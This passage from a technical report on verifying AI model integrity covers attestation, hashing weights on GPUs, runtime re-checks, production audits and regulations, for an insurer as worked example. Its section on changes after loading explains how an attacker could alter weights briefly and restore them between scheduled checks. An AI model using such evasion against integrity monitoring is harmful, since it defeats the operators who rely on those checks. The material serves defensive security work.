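2. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel does it for the model-serving software.
3. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the recorded hashes, the challenge and a public key the server has just created.
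5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, confirms that the challenge is its own and compares each hash with the value it expects.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's key with the public key from the report and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing, and the server can't read the model.

In this measured start-up, no program has to vouch for itself. A tampered bootloader could record a false hash of itself, but the code before it has already recorded the true one. The hardware also has to stop later software from erasing that record. Apple, for example, keeps such hashes in hardware registers on its devices. A common design doesn't let software overwrite a register at all. Software can only add a measurement *m* to the current value *r*, and the hardware then computes

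*r*′ = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two values. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. A tampered kernel can add more entries, but it can't remove the one that exposes it.

The challenge prevents an intruder from replaying a report that the server made before he broke in. The public key protects the model's key if he instead passes the challenge to a clean server and returns that server's report as his own. The key service would then encrypt the model's key for the clean server, and he couldn't decrypt it.

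Nothing measures the read-only code that runs first, so the verifier has to trust the chip maker for that code. The maker's certificate also shows only that the chip is genuine, and an attacker who has a genuine chip can produce a valid report. Birkholz and colleagues point out that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so an owner may want a verifier to trust only the owner's machines. With a dozen servers, the insurer can list their keys.

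The procedure adds another way for a server to fail. No server can get the key if the verifier is unreachable, or if an engineer updates the kernel and forgets to update the expected hash. The insurer would need at least two copies of the verifier and a routine for changing the expected values before each update.

The server can get a signed result from a verifier and show it to each customer, including the broker. Birkholz and colleagues compare this arrangement to a passport. The broker then has to trust whoever issued the result. If the insurer runs the verifier itself, the broker again has to rely on the insurer's word.

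### How a model's digest gets into the report

The main example in RFC 9334 covers measurements of a bootloader and a kernel, and mentions that an application could come next. A model is a further layer, which a system that measures only programs will miss. Here are the measurements from two of the insurer's servers, with invented digests.

| Measurement | Server with version 5 | Server with version 4 |
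|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 5a0c…71f2 | 5a0c…71f2 |
| Kernel | e913…06bd | e913…06bd |
| Download and model-serving software | 3c77…a84e | 3c77…a84e |
| Model | 4be1…c6d8 | 83d0…2f71 |

Without the last row, the two sets of measurements are identical. Both reports would be genuine and the verifier would accept both, though one server is running last year's model. A poisoned model would pass in the same way.

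The download program can add the row by computing the model's root digest as the files arrive and recording it in a register before the server starts. The report already includes the program's own hash, so the verifier knows which program computed the digest. Alternatively, the insurer can write the accepted digest into the program's settings and have the kernel measure those settings. The report then doesn't list the model, but a verifier who knows that the program refuses all other models can infer which one is running.

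In both cases the verifier still needs the right digest, which comes from the producer's signed manifest. Remote attestation therefore adds to model signing but can't replace it.

Encryption alone doesn't prove which model is running either. NVIDIA proposes delivering models encrypted and attesting the hardware and software, so that a producer's weights stay secret and under its exclusive control on a customer's machines. But some common forms of encryption don't detect changes, and flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted weights, so an attacker who can't read the model could still damage it. The insurer should use a form that detects changes, and check the producer's signature after decryption.

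After the server decrypts the model, the server's memory needs protection too. A trusted execution environment is a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the cloud provider's administrators. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate a whole virtual machine this way. Intel has specified an extension, TDX Connect, to bring graphics processors inside the same boundary.

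### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system of the same name, introduced in 2024, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The user's device acts as both verifier and relying party. It receives a list of available servers, checks their certificates and compares their attested measurements with a public log of Apple's software releases. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it, and the load balancers that route it never have the key.

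The servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system. Each one runs only code on a list that Apple has signed for that server, and nobody can add code while it is running. The servers have no remote shell, so Apple's staff can't log in, even during an outage. These restrictions address a general weakness of measured start-up, which records the software only as it was when the server started. If an intruder gets into an ordinary server through a bug an hour later, the recorded hashes don't change. If no new code can run, the measurements are more likely to stay accurate.

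Apple committed to publishing each production release for inspection within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if an update replaces it. Until then, a device may trust software that no outsider has examined. But Apple can't remove a release from the log without detection, so it would risk being caught later if the release were malicious. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers download the releases, check that the log is consistent and run the software on a Mac.

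Model files have the same integrity protection as the operating system's own files, but Apple's commitment to a public log covers code. A user can verify that a server runs software that protects its model files, but in its announcement, Apple doesn't promise a public digest of the weights. For the broker to tell version 5 from a 4-bit copy, the log would need an entry for each model.

Few companies can design their own chips and operating system. The 2026 version of Private Cloud Compute is closer to something the insurer could rent. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that some requests now go to Google Cloud, on machines with NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel processors that use TDX. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. When Apple announced the change, it was still phasing in the full set of protections.

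### Hashing weights on the graphics processor

The insurer's download program hashes the model on the ordinary processor. Some fast systems bypass that processor and copy weights from storage directly into the graphics processor's memory, so a check on the ordinary processor misses them. *Sentry*, which Andrew Gan and Zahra Ghodsi of Purdue University presented in October 2025, hashes the weights in the graphics processor's memory.

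A graphics processor is fast because it does thousands of operations at once, so Sentry hashes the weights in parallel. It cuts them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes each block in a separate thread, and combines the hashes in pairs to build a Merkle tree, the structure behind Sigstore's log. For the insurer's 140 GB, that would mean about 17 million blocks and 25 rounds of combining.

The layers of a model usually lie scattered around the processor's memory. The researchers tried three ways of dealing with this:

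- Copying all the layers into one continuous area is simple, but it doubles the memory needed.
- Hashing each layer separately gives a digest for each one, so a verifier can tell which layers a fine-tuning run changed. It is slow for models with many layers.
- Hashing the layers in place, with a table that tells each thread where its block begins, was the fastest method in most tests. For the largest model it needed 54 MB of extra memory, against 8.6 GB for copying.

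In tests on models with 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters, Sentry ran on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 and Sigstore's method ran on a 64-core AMD processor. Sentry's in-place hashing was 11 to 269 times as fast as the Sigstore baseline.

The top figure is for SHA-3, a newer hash function. Most model signatures use SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions to compute. With SHA-256, Sentry was at most 30 times as fast as the baseline on the A6000 and 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The baseline hashed each model as a single stream, so the sharding in OpenSSF's signing tool would close part of the gap. Sentry's advantage is clearest when the weights never pass through the CPU.

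The insurer's model is about 16 times as large as the biggest one in the tests, and it wouldn't fit in the A6000's 48 GB of memory. A server would have to split it across several processors, and many model servers also merge or rearrange tensors as they load them. Either change can alter the digest of the weights in memory, so the producer and the insurer would have to agree on a layout. The producer would also have to sign that digest separately, because the digest in its OMS manifest covers the bytes of the files.

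Sentry hashes only tensors, not the configuration, tokenizer or chat template, so the insurer should continue to hash those files in the ordinary way. Sentry also assumes that the machine running it is secure. An intruder who controls the operating system could report the expected digest without hashing anything.

Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, aim to remove that assumption. Their verifier, also from October 2025, computes SHA-256 or SHA-384 digests on Intel graphics processors and arranges them in a Merkle tree. They want the hashing and the model to run inside one TDX boundary so that the hardware can attest to both, but their feature table lists hardware attestation for future hardware, not the current version.

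The paper claims to cut the time for checking a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but it contains no measurements, and its performance results section is only a heading. It also claims a checking time of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which could apply only to weights already on the graphics processor. The paper gives the connection to that processor a speed of 32 GB a second, so moving the insurer's model there would take over four seconds.

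The example code has more serious problems. It reads the model file to hash it, then reads the file again to load the model, so the file can change between the check and the load, which the design is meant to prevent. It also marks the model as verified before checking any signature, and it checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys. For a model too large for the processor's memory, the design hashes one chunk at a time and discards each before loading the next, so the weights that run are a fresh, unhashed copy. Hashing and running the same bytes is a good idea, but an operator shouldn't copy this implementation.

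### Trusted hardware during training

Atlas, the proposal by Spoczynski, Melara and others for tracking a model's history, uses trusted hardware earlier in the model's life. According to *Sentry*, the Atlas program that collects attestations runs inside a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX. It records provenance using C2PA, a standard for documenting where digital content comes from.

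In the insurer's chain, the training service signs a statement that it turned the producer's model and a set of old claims into a new model. A verifier can tell who signed this statement but not whether someone altered the program that wrote it. With a hardware report attached, the verifier can also check which program wrote the statement. If the signing key never leaves the protected environment, an administrator of the training cluster can no longer forge a statement just by copying the key from the disk.

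As with trusted hardware for quantization, someone would still have to read the training script, and the record wouldn't show poisoned examples among the old claims.

### Changes after loading

A server may run for months without reloading its model, and in that time a memory fault can flip a bit in the weights. Data-centre hardware usually has error-correcting memory, which repairs most single-bit faults, but some errors get through. Attackers can also change weights in memory. According to Spoczynski and Melara, they can do this by exploiting bugs that let a program write outside its own memory, or by using malicious devices that access memory directly.

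A summarising model's weights should stay the same while it runs, so the server can hash them again at any time and compare the result with the digest from loading. An example command in Spoczynski and Melara's paper repeats the check every 30 seconds.

If one pass over the insurer's weights takes *c* seconds and the server makes a pass every *T* seconds, the checks use a share *c*/*T* of the graphics processors' time, assuming the server can't answer requests during a pass. When *c* is 3 seconds, checking every 30 seconds uses 10 per cent of that time, and checking every 10 minutes uses 0.5 per cent.

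The longer interval delays detection. If the server writes one summary every two seconds, an altered model could write up to 300 summaries between checks 10 minutes apart, compared with 15 between checks 30 seconds apart. With either interval, the insurer's staff would know to review the summaries written since the last successful check. To avoid a 3-second pause, the server could check a twentieth of the weights every 30 seconds, which would cover the whole model in 10 minutes with the same total checking time.

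These checks work well for accidental faults, because a flipped bit stays in place until the server reloads the weights. They are less reliable against an attacker, who can change the weights, influence one claim and then restore the original values. If the altered weights are in memory for *d* seconds, the checks run every *T* seconds and the attacker doesn't know when they happen, the chance of catching him is roughly *d*/*T*. A change that lasts one minute has a 10 per cent chance of being caught if the checks are 10 minutes apart. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid the checks.

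An attacker who can change the weights may also be able to change the checking program or the expected digest. The insurer can make this harder by running the program in an isolated environment and having a different machine compare the digests. Re-checking also has to cover any adapters an operator adds while the server runs.

### When the extra layer is worth its cost

Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken some hardware attestation. Processor makers have generally replied that they don't design these products to resist such attacks, and that data centre operators have to control access to their sites.

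Apple goes further and includes a skilled attacker with physical access in its threat model for Private Cloud Compute. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacture, fits a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the later checks. To limit the damage from one compromised server, a user's device encrypts each request for only some of the servers, and an independent relay hides the user's internet address. An attacker therefore can't easily steer a chosen person's requests to the compromised server. On Google Cloud, Apple supplements confidential computing by requiring attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so an attacker can't succeed by breaking only one vendor's scheme.

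An ordinary operator is unlikely to match these precautions, but it can choose a data centre with good physical security and accept reports only from machines it knows are there.

The loss of speed is hard to judge. Google Cloud advertises confidential machines with graphics processors as having "minimal performance impact", but as their seller it is not an independent source. For a small team, maintaining expected values and keeping a verifier available may be a bigger burden than losing a few per cent of speed.

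Whether the effort is worthwhile depends largely on how many parties have to trust one another. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the computing service provider. If the insurer runs the model on its own machines for its own staff, it controls the data and the service, and its main worry is an intruder. It should first finish the load-time check, restrict access to the servers and keep their software up to date, because these measures cost less and stop attacks that are more likely.

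If the insurer rents its servers and has to keep customers' claims from the provider's staff, it may need confidential machines for that reason alone. Adding the model's digest to the machines' reports is then worth the little extra work. A producer that wants to keep its weights secret on the insurer's machines has a similar reason to want attestation, since without it the producer would have to hand over the key with no evidence that the machine will protect the weights.

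The broker has the strongest case for this check, because it can't inspect the files, the server or the log. It should ask for a report that covers the weights, configuration, chat template and any adapters. It should also ask for an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested machine, because otherwise the insurer could show the broker a report from one server and answer its requests from another.

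Repeated hashing on graphics processors is harder to justify for now. An operator whose model makes high-stakes decisions for months between restarts might want it, but should first measure the overhead on its own hardware. The insurer can get some of the same benefit by replacing each server weekly, which loads a fresh copy of the weights and repeats the full check.

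## Auditing the models already in production

Most companies will already have models in service when they introduce these checks. The insurer installed some of its models before it had a policy, and its board now wants to know how many of them carry a valid attestation. A manager on the security team has to find out, but the deployment settings give her only part of the answer because they list the models engineers meant to run, which may differ from the files the servers loaded.

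She takes six steps for every model:

1. List it, with its adapters and any copies on phones or laptops.
2. Record the digest of the files the server actually loaded.
3. Find the attestation for that digest.
4. Verify the attestation again under today's policy.
5. Confirm that the load-time check ran and that it could have refused the model.
6. If any step fails, log an exception with a named owner and an end date.

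### Finding every model

The report's percentages leave out any model that isn't on the list. The cluster's records cover the models that run there. To find the others, she can check the cloud bill for rented graphics processors, the bucket's access log for machines that download model files, and the firewall's log for machines that contact Hugging Face.

Each adapter needs its own entry with its own digest, because its name can stay the same when its weights change.

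Copies on devices are harder to check. Suppose 400 claims adjusters carry phones with a small model that assesses photos of damaged cars. The software that manages the phones can collect the model's digest from phones that have connected recently. A phone that has been offline for two months counts as unknown, even if every other phone has the right model.

The insurer may also use models through another company's service, where it has no files to hash. These belong on a separate list. For each one, she can ask the supplier for a hardware report that covers the model, or record that the insurer can't verify it.

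### From the loaded digest to a result

The best source for the digest is the log of the load-time check, because the check computed the digest as the files arrived. If a server has no such log, the auditor can hash the files on its disk, but someone may have changed them since the server read them. Restarting the server with the check switched on removes this doubt, but the largest models take 40 minutes to download.

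She then searches for the attestation by digest, since a name like claims-model can refer to several sets of files. She verifies it on her own machine with her own copy of the accepted keys. An "accepted" entry from January may be out of date, because the insurer may since have withdrawn a signer, approved a newer version or let a malware scan expire.

For the fifth step, she compares the check's log with the cluster's separate record of server starts. If the cluster recorded 31 starts and the check logged 28, three loads were not checked. She also needs the check's settings and the result of its latest test, because a check in warn mode runs on every load but doesn't block any.

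Four entries in her audit might look like this:

| Deployment | Digest loaded | Attestation today | Load-time check | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims summaries | 4be1…c6d8 | Valid | Enforced | None |
| Fraud detection | 62ad…90b3 | Valid | Warns only | Enforce from 1 March |
| Customer chat | c01f…7e45 | None | None | Exception until 31 March |
| Damage photos | 8d52…1ba9 on 371 of 400 phones | Valid | Enforced by the app | Trace 29 phones |

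The exception for customer chat should state why the model has no attestation, who will fix it and what limits apply until then, such as no access to the internet. The owner should be someone who can order the work. When the end date passes, the check should block the model the next time it starts, because an exception that nobody has to renew tends to become permanent. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often their promotion gate needs policy exceptions. The insurer could report the same figure and how many exceptions it has renewed more than once.

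### Signed, valid and enforced

The board's question has three possible answers, so the report should define its terms:

- **Signed**: a signature accompanies the model, whether or not it verifies.
- **Validly signed**: the signature matches the loaded files, and the attestation satisfies the current policy.
- **Enforced at load**: the model is validly signed, and a check that could have refused it ran at the latest load on every server.

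Suppose the insurer has 120 deployments, where a deployment is one model configured for one service. The dozen servers that summarise claims therefore count as one deployment.

| Measure | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 96 | 80% |
| Validly signed | 84 | 70% |
| Enforced at load | 78 | 65% |

Twelve deployments have a signature that would no longer pass verification. In seven of them, engineers edited a file after the producer signed it. Three run an old version, and two have a signer the insurer no longer accepts. These need attention soon even if nobody suspects an attack, because any of them with an enforcing check will fail at its next restart. Another six are validly signed but unprotected. Four have a check in warn mode, and two download their models by a route that has no check.

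If the board wants a single figure, it should be 65 per cent, because the 80 per cent figure includes models that would have loaded even without a signature.

Even 65 per cent overstates coverage, because the 78 enforced deployments handle only 40 per cent of the insurer's requests. The customer chat model alone handles 35 per cent. Enforcing the check on that model would raise the count to 79, or about 66 per cent of deployments, but the share of requests to 75 per cent.

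Counting requests is also an imperfect measure, because the claims model may handle two per cent of them and still influence every payment the insurer makes. The report should give both percentages and name each unprotected model that affects money, health or legal rights.

The figures can also get worse because the audit has improved. If next quarter's search finds 30 forgotten deployments without a check, the enforced share falls to 78 out of 150, or 52 per cent. The board should know beforehand that this may happen, because otherwise the manager will have a reason not to search for forgotten deployments.

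### What 60 clean loads establish

An auditor may want to examine some loads by hand, for example by comparing the log, the attestation and the policy that applied that day. Suppose the servers loaded models 2,000 times last quarter. The auditor picks 60 of them at random and finds that the check ran properly every time.

If a share *p* of all loads had skipped the check, the chance of finding none in a sample of 60 would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The largest *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes the chance 5 per cent:

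*p* = 1 − 0.05¹ᐟ⁶⁰ ≈ 0.049

So the true failure rate could still be nearly 5 per cent, or almost 100 of the 2,000 loads. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, here 3/60 = 5 per cent. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the auditor would need about 300 loads with no failures.

The auditor has to draw the sample from the cluster's record of server starts, because the check's own log omits any load that skipped the check. If a program can read both records, it's better to compare all 2,000 loads and use sampling only for the work that needs a person.

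A clean sample is also weak evidence that the check would catch an attack. Presumably nobody tampered with those 60 models, so a check that accepts everything would have passed all 60 as well.

### Testing whether the check refuses

To find out whether the check can reject a model, someone has to run it on models that should fail. Keeping a few bad models for this purpose, as suggested earlier, works only if each has a single fault and the tester knows which result to expect.

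| Test | Preparation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Change one byte | Alter the chat template in a copy of the approved model, then repeat with the weights | Refusal that names the altered file |
| Remove the signature | Delete model.sig | Refusal because the signature is missing |
| Use a wrong signer | Sign the unaltered files with a genuine certificate issued to someone else by the accepted authority | Refusal because the policy doesn't accept this signer |
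| Offer an old version | Restore version 4 with its original signature | Refusal because the policy requires version 5 |
| Make the trust service unavailable | Block the connection to the server that supplies the withdrawal list | Refusal after a timeout, logged as an incomplete check |

A refusal shows that a rule works only if that rule caused it. Version 4's malware scan probably expired long ago, so the check may refuse the old model under the scan rule even if someone has deleted the version rule. The tester should first give version 4 a fresh scan attestation. Similarly, the wrong signer needs a genuine certificate, because a homemade one tests only whether the check recognises the authority that issued it.

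The expected result of the last test depends on whether servers may use a saved withdrawal list. Some companies allow this for, say, 24 hours, in which case the model should start while the saved copy is within the limit and fail to start once it's too old. Allowing or forbidding saved copies is defensible, but the company should write down the expected result before the test, and no setting should let the server skip the list.

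The test set also needs an unaltered, approved model, which should start. A check that looks for signatures in the wrong folder will find none and refuse every model, so it would pass the first four tests for the wrong reason and also block the company's next release.

The tests should run on the production cluster with its real settings, on servers that receive no requests. A small model is enough for most tests, but the tester should occasionally use a full-size one because of the memory problem that Kliukovkin found and CoSAI's paper doesn't cover. The tester should also try routes that may bypass the check, such as loading a cached copy, restarting a container or adding an adapter at run time.

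Results often point to a specific fault:

| Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| An altered model starts, and the log records a failed check | The check is in warn mode |
| The cluster records more starts than the check does | A cache, a container restart or an unlabelled pod skips the check |
| The check catches altered weights but not an altered template | The manifest leaves out the small files |
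| A model from the wrong signer starts | The policy accepts anyone the authority has certified |
| Many good models fail on the same day | A scan attestation or release record has expired |
| One server refuses files that the others accept | That server has a bad disk or a damaged download |

### After a failed check

When a real model fails, the server should stay off while the insurer starts a replacement from its second bucket. One automatic retry is reasonable because it fixes a damaged download, but unlimited retries would hide a failing disk and repeat a long download all night.

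The check deletes the rejected copy from the server, so the evidence is in the bucket. An engineer should save the model files and the bucket's access log before anyone overwrites those files with a clean model. The engineer can then compare the saved files with the signed manifest to see which ones differ, and check the log to see who wrote them. A changed README is probably a colleague's careless mistake, but a changed chat template deserves a proper investigation.

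NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises operators to abort a training run and audit the whole training database if it fails its certificate check. The insurer should likewise check every model in the bucket, including those that loaded successfully last week, because an intruder who changed one model could probably write to the others.

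Switching the check to warn mode should require a second person's approval, and the change should expire within hours. Someone handling a problem overnight may be tempted to leave the check in that mode until somebody has time to look.

### After a signer is compromised

A stolen signing key is harder to deal with, because the affected models may already be running. Suppose the producer announces that a thief may have had its release key as early as 3 March. The insurer adds the signer to its withdrawal list from that date, but this affects only servers that start after the list is updated.

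With an inventory, the manager can find the rest in minutes. Nine deployments use models from this producer. For six, a trusted timestamp shows that the producer signed the files before 3 March, so those deployments can stay in service. Staff should stop the other three at once and review what those models wrote since they were first loaded. Without the inventory, she would have to ask every team in the company which models it uses, and some teams might not know.

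The three services then need a replacement. In the NIST guidance *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) recommend deciding in advance when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. They also suggest being ready to stop a model at any time and carry on by other means. The insurer should rehearse returning to an earlier version, because its version rule will block the old model until someone with authority changes the policy.

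Theft of the validation team's key would be worse. The policy for every model requires that team's approval, so withdrawing the key would make every server refuse to load its model at the next restart. The team would have to compare each digest with test records that the thief couldn't have altered, then sign its approvals again with a new key.

### Models whose producers don't sign

The audit found 24 deployments with no signature. The insurer can't make outside producers sign, and switching off all 24 services would be excessive. It can introduce the requirement in stages instead:

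1. For two months, the check only warns about these models. Reviewers download a fresh copy of each one, record the exact commit, scan and test the files, and sign an attestation of their own.
2. From the third month, every new deployment needs a signature from either the producer or the reviewers.
3. From the sixth month, the check refuses every model without one, apart from those with a current exception.

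Engineers often call the reviewers' signature a counter-signature, although in this case there is no first signature. CoSAI allows this signature under its rule that other parties may make separate claims about a model.

A serious objection is that the reviewers certify only the files they received. If an attacker replaced the weights on the hub before a reviewer downloaded them, the counter-signature will protect the attacker's version from then on. Scans and tests may not reveal the change, for reasons already discussed.

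The objection is correct, and the insurer can only partly answer it. A reviewer can ask the producer to confirm the digest through a channel other than the hub, or compare the files with a copy that another team downloaded months ago. Downloading the model twice on the same day adds little, since a compromised page would supply both copies. But the counter-signature protects against every later change, whether on the hub, on an engineer's laptop or in the bucket, which is a considerable improvement for a model the company was going to run anyway.

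The reviewers should therefore claim only what they know. They might write "downloaded from this page at this commit on 4 February, scanned, tested and approved for customer chat". Their statement shouldn't name the producer as the signer or describe how the model was trained. The audit should also count models signed by reviewers separately from those signed by producers. If the reviewers sign all 24, the share of signed deployments rises to 100 per cent, while the share signed by producers stays at 80 per cent.

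Manual review is the only basis for signing these models, although CoSAI (2025) promotes model signing on its website with the claim that automated verification "eliminates manual security reviews". The NSA advises companies to consider requiring model providers to formally certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. This certification is worth asking for, but a letter about "our model" can't be checked at load time, so the insurer should ask the provider to include the model's digest.

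### CoSAI's maturity levels

CoSAI's three maturity levels, mentioned earlier as a guide for signing tools, can also help an operator decide what to ask of each supplier.

| Level | What it adds | A question the auditor can then answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | A signature that ties the files to their creator | Are these the files the producer released? |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Verifiable links to the models and data it depends on | Which of our models descend from base model B? |
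| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy integration | Signed details of training, properties and compliance, which software can compare with a policy | Which of our models used a dataset we no longer allow? |

The second level is most useful after someone discovers a problem in a model. If researchers find a backdoor in base model B, for example, an insurer with linked signatures can list the affected models the same day.

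The levels describe the signatures and give little indication of whether anyone checks them. If a server loads a model without checking its attestation, the audit counts the model only as validly signed, even if the attestation is complete at the third level. It makes sense for most operators to enforce the first level everywhere before asking any supplier for the third. Models that the company fine-tunes or quantizes are an exception, because they need the second level's links to connect them to the producer's release.

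Suppliers will be at different levels for years. CoSAI recommends that a system built for full provenance should "gracefully degrade" when a partner offers only basic signatures, while keeping appropriate security guarantees. But if the check accepts whatever level it finds, an attacker who can't forge a provenance record may delete it so that the model is treated as first-level. The policy should therefore set a minimum level for each producer in advance. If a producer has supplied provenance since January, the check should refuse a model from that producer that arrives without a record in June.

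### What official texts require

A consultant may tell the insurer that the law now requires signed models. The official texts most often cited for this are NIST's guidance, the joint data-security guidance, the European standard EN 304 223 (ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025) and two EU laws. The AI Act sets cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 15*), and the Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements sold in the EU.

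| Text | Status | What it asks for | Does it name model signatures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A | Advice | Verify the integrity and provenance of acquired models and adapters before use; audit models periodically | Yes, as a recommendation |
| NSA, CISA and partners | Advice | Sign and hash datasets; seek assurances from model providers | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Standard | Keep an inventory; authenticate assets; publish hashes of model components | No |
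| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, for high-risk systems | Resist attempts by outsiders to alter a system's outputs or performance | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Law, for products with digital elements | Protect programs, data and configuration against unauthorised changes | No |

None of the five requires producers to sign models. Booth and colleagues come closest, asking producers for "cryptographic hashes or digital signatures" for a model and its components, and separately for digital signatures on changes to a model. A producer that publishes only hashes follows the first recommendation but not the second. Their guidance is voluntary outside government and excludes deployment and operation, so it doesn't cover the load-time check. They give high priority to verifying acquired models but only medium priority to supplying the hashes or signatures needed to verify them.

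The joint guidance, which is not binding, recommends digital signatures for datasets, preferably of a kind that quantum computers can't break. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the guidance on 22 May and "encouraged" operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review it.

ETSI's standard, adopted on 8 December 2025, uses stronger language. Under it, developers "shall" release cryptographic hashes for model components so that others can verify their authenticity. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard. It binds only companies that claim to follow it or are required to by contract or law. Hashes stored next to the model also can't establish authenticity, for the reason given earlier.

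The standard's rules for operators are more useful to the insurer's manager. Operators must keep a comprehensive inventory and logs that support investigations. For any model that isn't well documented or secured, they must also document a justification for using it, assess the risk and put mitigating controls in place. Her audit and list of exceptions would meet much of this. ETSI also expects operators to share the justification with the system's users.

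Article 15 imposes a general legal duty to give high-risk systems cybersecurity appropriate to the risks, including measures against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components "where appropriate". Someone who swaps a model's weights is trying to alter its outputs, so a signature check would be good evidence of compliance, though a regulator could accept other measures.

The duty also starts later than many older guides state. According to National Law Review, an amending regulation moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to CMS. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (FPF, 2026). The insurer should first find out whether the rules apply. The Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk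 assessment for life and health insurance, so a model that summarises motor and home claims may well fall outside it.

The Cyber Resilience Act puts its duties on manufacturers, so it could matter to the insurer if the insurer sells software containing a model, but probably not for a model on its own servers. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Recital 77 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that makers of high-risk systems covered by both laws can use compliance with one set of cybersecurity requirements to demonstrate compliance with the other. The EU has already moved the AI Act's dates once, so a compliance team should check the official text of both laws before planning around their dates.

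CoSAI's bolder legal claim is that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", but nothing in these texts supports it. A signature would help a producer show that somebody else altered a model, but if the fault was in the original files, it would help the customer prove who released them.

No law will make suppliers sign their models, so the insurer has to ask for signatures in its contracts. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that states which party is responsible for each security practice and how that party will attest that it has carried it out. The insurer's version should require a signature over the complete artefact, notice within a day if a signing key is stolen, and a named contact who can be reached by phone.
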